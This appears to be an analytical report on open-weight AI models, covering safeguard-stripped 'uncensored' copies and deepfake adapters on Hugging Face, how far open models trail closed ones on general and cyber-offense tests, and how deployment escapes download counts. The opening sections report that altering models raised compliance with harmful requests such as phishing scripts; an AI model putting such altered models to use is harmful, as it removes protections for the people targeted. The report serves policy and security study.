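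Hugging Face took down some but not all of the models described in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* after the news site sent it their addresses. The site's follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the users still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. A US senator later asked Hugging Face, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), what review it applied before such tools became public.

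Removals also affect counts of language models. One repackager's account, with 936 copies, or 11 percent of the copies in 10a Labs' data, disappeared from the Hub after 10a Labs had collected its data. A later search would have missed all 936. 10a Labs states that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't trace them. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence of spread, having found 33 percent of their uncensored models on at least one of five other hubs.

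### Copies, downloads and applications

In 10a Labs' data, original altered models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. Other accounts posted about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Compression seems to preserve the altered behaviour. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 72 percent for the models they came from.

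The number of people these copies reach is less clear. In Sokhansanj's data, quantised models make up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. Yet a single repackager accounts for 21.5 percent of downloads, so the analysis, which relied on labels, probably missed many quantised copies.

Software built on altered models is better evidence of use than an upload. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had earlier reviewed 229 projects by hand and judged 14, or 6 percent, malicious. Much of the difference may come from the studies' definitions, and neither study shows how many people use the software.

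### How much risk the variants add

One can reasonably argue that altered language models add little risk. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads, not many more than the 38.4 million of one mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025 was uncensored. People who want a model without safeguards can also choose one that never had any. Even with no alteration, one DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent of the unsafe prompts. About two fifths of altered models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. A small model that agrees to write malware may not be able to write working malware, and the behavioural tests did not check this.

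The opposite argument is based on how much the alterations change models' behavior and how quickly altered models spread. In Sokhansanj's tests, alteration raised compliance with requests such as those for phishing scripts from almost zero to more than 75 percent. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original altered models a month before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. Some altered models also reach the public through commercial services. Lin and colleagues identified a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on two altered models under other names.

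For image models, the evidence of serious harm is much stronger, because an adapter can hurt someone without frontier capabilities. One download is enough to make unlimited images of a person, and Hawkins and colleagues found that one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. How much of the harm depends on adapters is less clear. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that 73 percent of monitored requests were sexual. Only 3 percent of the audited tools showed any sign of moderating their output. If general-purpose tools can produce the same images, a count of deepfake adapters understates the problem, and deleting the adapters solves only part of it.

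For language models, the risk depends mostly on what the parent model can do, since an altered copy of a weak model is still weak. If the parent can break into computer networks, an altered copy would give that ability to anyone with the hardware to run it.

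## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The danger added by altered models depends largely on the capability lag, which is how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests, but some comes from using the same name for two different calculations.

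### Two calculations on one series

Suppose that the best closed and open-weight models reached these scores, each on the first day of the month:

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | January | June | 5 months |
| 110 | April | September | 5 months |
| 120 | July | none by 1 December | unknown, at least 5 months |

The first calculation fixes a score *s* and compares two dates:

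lag(s) = T_open(s) − T_closed(s)

The lag at a score *s* is the time from T_closed(s), the date when a closed model first scored at least *s*, to T_open(s), the same date for open-weight models. The lag is five months at a score of 110, but it can't be calculated yet at 120 because no open-weight model has scored that high. An average that leaves out unfinished lags will tend to be too low, because long lags are more likely than short ones to be unfinished.

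The second calculation takes the best open score on day *t*, written b(t), and measures how long ago a closed model first reached it:

current lag(t) = t − T_closed(b(t))

On 1 December the best open score is 110, which a closed model reached in April, so the current lag is eight months.

The current lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. In this series it rises from five months in June to eight at the end of August, drops back to five in September and reaches eight again by December. It averages six and a half months over that half-year, although both finished lags were five months. An average over every day will therefore be longer than an average over release days alone, even for the same models.

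In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made both calculations using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on the index. No open-weight model had beaten that score by 3 December, so the current lag had grown to 93 days.

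Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed Ergo's score four weeks earlier, so the lag for open-weight models as a whole was at most 148 days at that score.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI first studied the lag in 2024 and estimated it at about a year. It compared models on individual benchmarks and by the computing power used in training, so its estimate doesn't belong in the same series as the later ones.

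Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it reported a lag of four months, but only for 1 January to 28 May 2026. That period is short and includes only a handful of leading open-weight models, so the extra month is weak evidence that the gap widened.

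The four-month figure depends heavily on how Epoch treats near ties. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and looks for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculates the index on random samples of its benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

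In the invented series, Epoch's rule shortens the measured lag by three months. The best open-weight model on 1 December ties with the closed model from April, eight months earlier. Epoch's rule counts from July, when a clearly better closed model appeared, so the lag is five months.

Individual scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval contains the central estimates for GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Epoch's paired comparisons partly reduce the problem, because a sample that favours one model often favours its rivals too.

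Epoch also measured the gap in points, which avoids the question of ties, and found an average of 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At that pace, 8 points of progress would take about eight months, so four months looks like the low end of what Epoch's data support.

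The point gaps from the two studies aren't comparable. The 2025 study reported a gap of about 7 points and compared it to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 data, those two models are only 2.7 points apart. Epoch must have recalculated the scale in between, so measuring a trend requires computing every year's gap from the same version of the index.

A free model may be useless to someone without the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, far more than a gaming computer can hold in memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, includes a separate estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

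Epoch's newer scores fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a good gaming card. The version that Alibaba hosts scored 144.9 in February 2026, and o3 had passed that score by April 2025. The lag is therefore at least ten months, and perhaps slightly longer for a 4-bit copy.

### The US government's evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares leading Chinese models with leading American ones. The Chinese models it has tested are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so its results can also be used to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models, and later Kimi K2 Thinking, trailed the best American models. In an evaluation published in May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed them by about eight months.

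CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI converts the abilities into a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

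On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Two of CAISI's benchmarks are not fully public, and V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because a developer can choose to report the tests on which its model does well.

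In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Kimi K3 and the newest figures

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on rankings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In the broader text ranking, Axios reported only that Kimi K3 had passed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk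 of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Other tests don't support that conclusion. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 95 days before that, on 23 April.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger difference in hacking ability, though it gives no lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Fedasiuk's claim of a "matter of weeks" may be fair for web design but is badly wrong for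 these tasks.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's cyber ability by how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It places GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3 and found a lag of six to seven months.

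AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) is the most recent result. It compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag on these tests is about five months. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

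### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because several groups tested it within weeks of its release.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding ability | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
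| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long cyberattacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the 3.4-month lag at GLM-5.2's own score. This model's lag ranges from two months to nearly seven, depending only on the test used.

CAISI's scores show where the differences arise:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
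|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | school mathematics, public | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions, public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software, public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive | hacking puzzles, public | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | building attacks from known flaws, public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

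The mathematics and science tests barely separate the three models, which all score near the maximum. On benchmarks this easy, an open-weight model can appear to have caught up only because the closed models' scores have little room to rise. An index that weights such tests heavily will show a short lag.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks probably explains part of the rest. A developer can train a model on tasks like those in a public test, or on leaked answers, and raise its score more than its underlying ability. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 36 behind on the private one. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate may therefore be too low. Distillation from closed models might add to the effect if a student model learns its teacher's answers to familiar questions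 more easily than the teacher's ability to handle new ones.

Public exposure can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are also public and show large gaps. Both require agentic work, in which a model plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes over many steps. AISI also found a longer lag on long tasks (nearly seven months) than on short ones (four months), though it treats the long-task figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in interpreting photos of furniture assembly.

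A comparison between open and closed models is fair only if every model gets a similar token budget. The time-horizon study first estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours. Horizons in the study have recently doubled every 5.7 months, so that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag between open and closed models.

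How testers run a model can also distort its score. Outside companies that host open-weight models may use heavily compressed copies or faulty settings, which would make these models look further behind than they are. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running them on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. It also tested some closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the cyber results compare GLM-5.2 with versions the public can't use.

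The measured lag depends on which release dates analysts use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, so using the announcement date adds nearly four months to any lag measured against it. An open-weight model also has two release dates if its maker offers online access before releasing the weights. The planned gap for Kimi K3 was only 11 days, but analysts studying what people can run privately should use the date the weights came out.

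These release dates do not show when a developer finished training. If the closed model that scored 110 in April had existed since January, its developer's technical lead over the open one might be eight months instead of five. The open-weight developer may also have held its model back, and outsiders rarely know how long either developer waited. Release dates are useful for estimating when the public gains an ability, but they are a poor guide to which laboratory had it first.

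Some closed models are released to the public late or never. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it scored far above GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, on ExploitBench. Raschka counts only publicly available models. Including restricted models would lengthen some lags, and including undisclosed ones might lengthen them further, by an unknown amount.

### Comparisons between countries

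The gap between Chinese and American models is separate from the gap between open and closed ones, though news coverage often merges the two. *The ATOM Report* compares the best open-weight models from each region. It found that, by Arena ratings, China's best open model overtook America's in December 2024, after the release of DeepSeek V3, and that Chinese models kept the lead through January 2026. By Raschka's figures, the Chinese and American open-weight leaders were about three months apart in December 2026. Neither comparison measures how far either country's open models trail closed ones.

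These regional series also need adjustment before anyone can extend them. Arena changed its standard scoring method in May 2025, so *The ATOM Report* adds 59.2 points to earlier ratings. On Artificial Analysis's index, the report gives the best Chinese open model 68.4 in January 2026. Yaroslavvb's data, from a later version of the same index, give GLM-5.2 a score of 51 in June 2026. The later score is lower because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, so a chart that joined the two versions would wrongly show open-weight models getting worse.

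Headlines also cause confusion. In September, the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented Mozilla's four-month figure as the current gap between China and the United States. Mozilla took the figure from Epoch AI, whose estimate covers open and closed models from any country and ends in May, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

### Whether the lag gives defenders a known warning

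AISI argues that the lag gives cyber defenders time to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them equally well. If the lag were always five months, a security agency could expect an equally dangerous open-weight model five months after a dangerous closed one appeared.

Events in 2026 partly support the argument. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed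 GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that its restricted release was wise, but the defenders clearly got a head start.

How long the head start lasted is less clear. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed what GLM-5.3 could do on 21 August, so the model was out by then. If it matched Mythos Preview, defenders had less than five months. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag leaves room for doubt about the match. Counting back from late August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from mid-October, when Epoch published the estimate, gives March or April, close to when it appeared. Whether the warning period had ended could therefore depend on which of the two definitions of lag is used.

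Past lags also vary too much to predict how long the next one will last. Excluding Ergo, the release-day lags that Raschka lists range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. AISI says its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Defenders learn how long a lag lasts only when it ends, as with the lag at 120 in the invented series.

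A model's average score across many tasks can hide how well it performs on the ability that matters. Kimi K3 led a web design ranking but did not gain full control in any of 41 attack tasks. Another model could trail on a general index and still excel at finding software flaws. A warning estimate should therefore be based on tests of the specific ability. The relevant threshold is the lowest score at which a model becomes dangerous, which may be well below the best closed model's score.

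A head start is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find and users install the fixes. Users may install a fix weeks after its release, and a published fix can even help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

In the same month, software makers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities that became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. The disclosures alone can't show whether the warning period was long enough, because defenders using closed models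 could produce the same surge as attackers using open ones.

The lag is good evidence that defenders will usually have some time, but it doesn't reliably show how much. If they plan around the average lag, they will be late whenever an open-weight model arrives sooner. The shortest recent lag is safer to plan around. It is about two months on Raschka's general index and is estimated at around four months for cyber tasks, though the cyber estimates come from only a few models.

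### Uptake delay

After an open-weight model matches a closed one, it takes more time to become widely used. Suppose the open-weight model that reached 110 in September in the invented series becomes widely used the following March. The capability lag is five months and the uptake delay is six, so eleven months pass between the first closed model of that quality and wide use of an open one. The uptake delay depends on how wide use is defined, for example as a fixed share of tokens on a service such as OpenRouter or a place among the most downloaded models.

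Longpre and colleagues looked for this delay in model sizes. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, because a few very large models pull up the mean. Newly created models were larger on average than downloaded ones, and their mean size was rising faster. The researchers infer that developers are scaling up models faster than most users can adopt them, and that the time between development and deployment "may span over a year".

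This is weak evidence for a delay of any particular length. A gap in size indicates a delay only if users eventually move to the larger models. Many never will, because a small model handles tasks like sorting documents well enough and costs less to run. A better test would follow individual large models and record how long each took to reach a set level of use.

Hugging Face's download ranking can make it look as if new models take years to catch on. In August, Hugging Face found that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. The ranking favours small models and those that old software keeps reloading, and a model released in July had only days to accumulate downloads, while older models had seven months. Some models catch on much faster, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash did on OpenRouter within about a month of its release.

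A short capability lag doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95, a modest difference. The capability of open-weight models had changed far more.

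Uptake delay matters to a government that wants to know when open-weight models will affect its economy. The delay offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can run a new model the day its weights come out, long before it appears in any ranking.

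## Estimating what the Hub does not see

Most use of a model happens after the download, on machines that send nothing back to the Hub. Other sources cover parts of that use: rival hubs, services that run models for customers, internet scans, surveys, and documents that companies give to investigators. Each covers different people, so combining them gives a range instead of a single figure.

### Where the record stops

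Suppose Fjord Lab publishes Heron on the Hub, and each load from the Hub counts as one download. In the first month, Heron's weights spread like this:

| What happens to Heron | Added to the Hub's count | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer downloads it into a company cache, which copies it to 200 servers | 1 | the retailer |
| A mirror, a site that keeps copies of the Hub's files, passes it to 3,000 people | 1 | the mirror's operator |
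| A volunteer uploads it to ModelScope, a Chinese hub, where 5,000 people download it | 1 | ModelScope |
| Somebody adds it to the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and 20,000 people fetch it | 1 | Ollama |
| A developer packs it into a container, a bundle of software that is ready to run, and 600 servers fetch the container from a registry | 1 | the registry, which counts containers and not models |
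| A cloud company adds it to its catalogue, and 400 businesses use it there | 1 | the cloud company |
| An engineer carries a copy on a disk to a factory network with no internet connection | 0 | nobody outside the factory |

The Hub has recorded six downloads, while people and servers elsewhere have received almost 29,000 copies.

The retailer uses its 200 servers to answer questions from a million customers. A software firm's test system loads Heron from the Hub 500 times a day for 20 working days and throws away the output. The Hub's count rises by 1 for the retailer and by 10,000 for the software firm.

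Airbnb may be a real example of the first kind. According to the IANS news report *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Together they perform about 120 million tasks a year, though a handful of downloads would have been enough to set them up.

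The same news report describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. No download counter could show that use, which is known only because US congressional investigators read Chinese procurement records.

The Hub's public figures leave out private repositories. In July 2026, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that half of the Fortune 500 companies had private or open models on the platform.

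### ModelScope and access from China

Since 2023, people in mainland China have generally been unable to reach Hugging Face without a mirror or a foreign connection. Many instead use ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation founded in November 2022.

People in China probably download Chinese models more often than the rest of the world does, so leaving out their downloads from ModelScope and mirrors lowers Chinese makers' share. Suppose 410 of 1,000 downloads on the Hub are of Chinese models. If ModelScope and the mirrors account for another 300 downloads, 240 of them of Chinese models, then Chinese makers' share is 650 out of 1,300, or 50 percent instead of 41 percent.

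Access limits also distort any count of where downloaders live. A developer in Shanghai who connects through Singapore looks like a user in Singapore, and a mirror that serves thousands of people may look like a single user. Hugging Face's finding that people mostly use models from their own region is therefore least reliable for China.

ModelScope has grown quickly. It had 16 million users and 70,000 models at the end of June 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), the platform's own report, gives more than 25 million users and 170,000 models. The Hub had about sixteen times as many models in February 2026. These figures don't show how many downloads ModelScope handles or which models its users choose. Many of its users may also use the Hub, so adding the two user totals could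 count some people twice.

Alibaba's total of 3 billion Qwen downloads gives a rough idea of how many downloads take place outside the Hub, but the estimate depends on the period the total covers. If the total is cumulative, as CCPIT reports, about one in twenty downloads took place outside the Hub. But *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位* (钟, 2026) says the downloads took place within six months, and attributes this to an official Alibaba announcement. In that case the share is nearly a third, if Alibaba counted correctly.

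光明网's *破100亿次！中国开源模型下载量全球第一* (2026), a state media article, puts cumulative downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion without naming the platforms. If Qwen has 3 billion downloads, other Chinese models would need another 7 billion to reach that total, but Qwen accounts for 82 percent of the Chinese downloads in *The ATOM Report*. The article's total may include search and image models, which the ATOM project leaves out. It shouldn't go into any estimate, because the article doesn't explain how it was calculated.

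### Scanning for exposed servers

Ollama's library shows how many times people have pulled, or fetched, each model. Like a download count, this is a running total, not a number of people. Internet scans provide better evidence of deployment because they find machines with a model installed.

By default, Ollama answers requests only from the computer it runs on. But the usual setup for its official container opens it to outside connections, and Ollama has no built-in password check. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then list the models on the server.

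*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans of the whole IPv4 internet for exposed servers from February 2025 to February 2026. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day, and the median address appeared on five. The daily figure is the better estimate of how many exposed servers run at once, because the yearly total includes short-lived experiments and can count a machine several times if its address changes.

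*Silent Brothers*, an earlier scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 13 percent of them produced nearly 76 percent of the observations. The two scans agree closely on location. Xu and colleagues found 29 percent of observations in China and 22 percent in the United States. SecurityWeek reports that about 30 percent of SentinelLABS's servers were in China and just over 20 percent in the United States. China's lead suggests that local use there is substantial, though servers aren't always in the same place as their owners.

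Neither scan can estimate the number of private servers. Companies that secure their servers properly don't appear, so the scans over-represent hobbyists and careless operators. The scans also miss machines that run vLLM or other software instead of Ollama, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to those programs.

Both scans rank Llama first and Qwen2 second, whereas Qwen had twice as many Hub downloads as Llama by March 2026. This difference may be weaker evidence against download rankings than it looks, because the scans' family labels appear to describe a model's architecture rather than its maker. In Xu and colleagues' data, the smallest version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 alone has more observations than Gemma 3, the third-ranked family, yet no SmolLM family appears in their top ten. They must have counted it under another label, almost certainly "llama", because it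 shares Llama's design. The same is true of Mistral's main model.

Removing those two models lowers Llama's share from 46 percent to 35. The four Meta models among the ten most common individual models add up to 11 percent, so Meta's true share is probably between 11 and 35 percent. The three Qwen labels in the top ten add up to 28 percent, or 21 percent without two small DeepSeek models that appear to be built on Qwen. These ranges overlap, so the scan doesn't show which maker is ahead.

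Installed models aren't necessarily used, either. The most common individual model is the smallest SmolLM2, which takes up only 271 megabytes and accounts for 8 percent of all observations. Xu and colleagues suggest that people set up common models and then leave the servers alone. Strangers may also have installed some of the copies, since an exposed server lets anyone add a model, and a tiny one is convenient for testing whether the server works.

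### Services that run models for customers

A hosted service has the most direct record of use, because every request passes through it. OpenRouter publishes token counts by model, but the historical data it gave the ATOM project covers only each month's ten most used open models. A developer whose traffic is spread over many smaller models may have none in the top ten. The data also leaves out use through a developer's own service, a cloud company or a private server.

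Within that top ten, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. By July, according to 龙, Chinese makers had the six most popular models of any kind on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Tokens measure the amount of text processed, so a few coding agents running all day can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions.

Data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and passes on AI requests for developers, differ from OpenRouter's. Open models handled nearly a third of Vercel's AI requests in June 2026. The two results don't contradict each other, because Vercel counts requests, OpenRouter counts tokens, and their customers differ. A single service of this kind is therefore an unreliable basis for estimating the open-weight share of all AI use.

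The large cloud companies publish less. Amazon's Bedrock catalogue includes models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Microsoft's Azure offers DeepSeek. A catalogue entry shows that customers can use a model, but only the cloud company's billing records would show how many do.

### What three companies told Congress

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It is the most detailed public account of private deployment so far. Its first finding is that American companies already use these models widely but that much of the use is "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

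The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They collected documents, written responses and internal evaluation records, and company staff briefed them. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers.

Public disclosures had drawn attention to all three companies. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap". Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the letter to DoorDash cited a post by one of the company's founders. Anysphere had built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. The investigation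 therefore shows what companies do once somebody has noticed them, but it can't show how many others have escaped notice.

DoorDash gave the committees details that hub data does not include. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to use, counting a family only if running it had cost $5,000 or more. That threshold is low, since all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. The count is also a poor guide to how much DoorDash depends on these models, because the company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

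Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would have missed their use of Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive defended the company by saying that it was not Alibaba's customer and gave no data to Chinese companies (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). According to IANS, the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

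The evidence for wide use is weaker. The chairs describe their three cases as illustrative and cite Chinese models' 41 percent share of downloads on the leading hub. That figure covers downloads from the whole world, many of them automated, so it doesn't measure adoption by American companies. Fortune (2026) reported two other cases in July. Siemens was experimenting with Chinese models, and the startup Lindy had reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's. But known cases give only a minimum number of users.

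The chairs also want Congress to support American open-weight models and to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress how far the Chinese models have spread. But the facts about each company come largely from its own records and answers, and companies under investigation had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models.

### The limits of company surveys

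A random survey could reach companies that never make the news. None of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in the Korean survey reported using Chinese AI services. When none of *n* randomly chosen companies reports something, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is about 3/*n*. For this survey, that is about 3 percent, if the sample was random and every company answered correctly.

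Correct answers are the harder condition to meet, because a manager may not know which models are in the products the company buys or which ones its engineers have downloaded. A better survey would ask separately about models the company runs itself, models it reaches through a cloud service, and models in products it buys. It would also set a threshold, such as DoorDash's $5,000, so that an afternoon's experiment doesn't count the same as a system that handles 80,000 conversations a day.

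### Whether downloads track use

*The ATOM Report* and Longpre and colleagues both rely on downloads as a proxy for use, but they disagree about whether OpenRouter's data can support that choice. The ATOM project defends downloads by citing a correlation based mainly on that data. Longpre and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter but rejected it because they consider its users and selection of models too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that aren't available through other APIs. If they are right, the correlation is weak support for using downloads.

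At the regional level, the two kinds of data agree fairly well. Chinese models had 62 percent of the downloads that the ATOM project recorded in the year to March 2026 and 72.7 percent of OpenRouter's top-ten tokens in January. However, the Chinese share rose in both series over the same period, and any two rising series will correlate even if neither is a good guide to the other. Comparing makers at a single point in time is a harder test:

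| Maker | Cumulative downloads, early 2026 | Share of OpenRouter's top-ten tokens, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | at most 14.4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 million | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 128 million | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi | very few | 27.2% |

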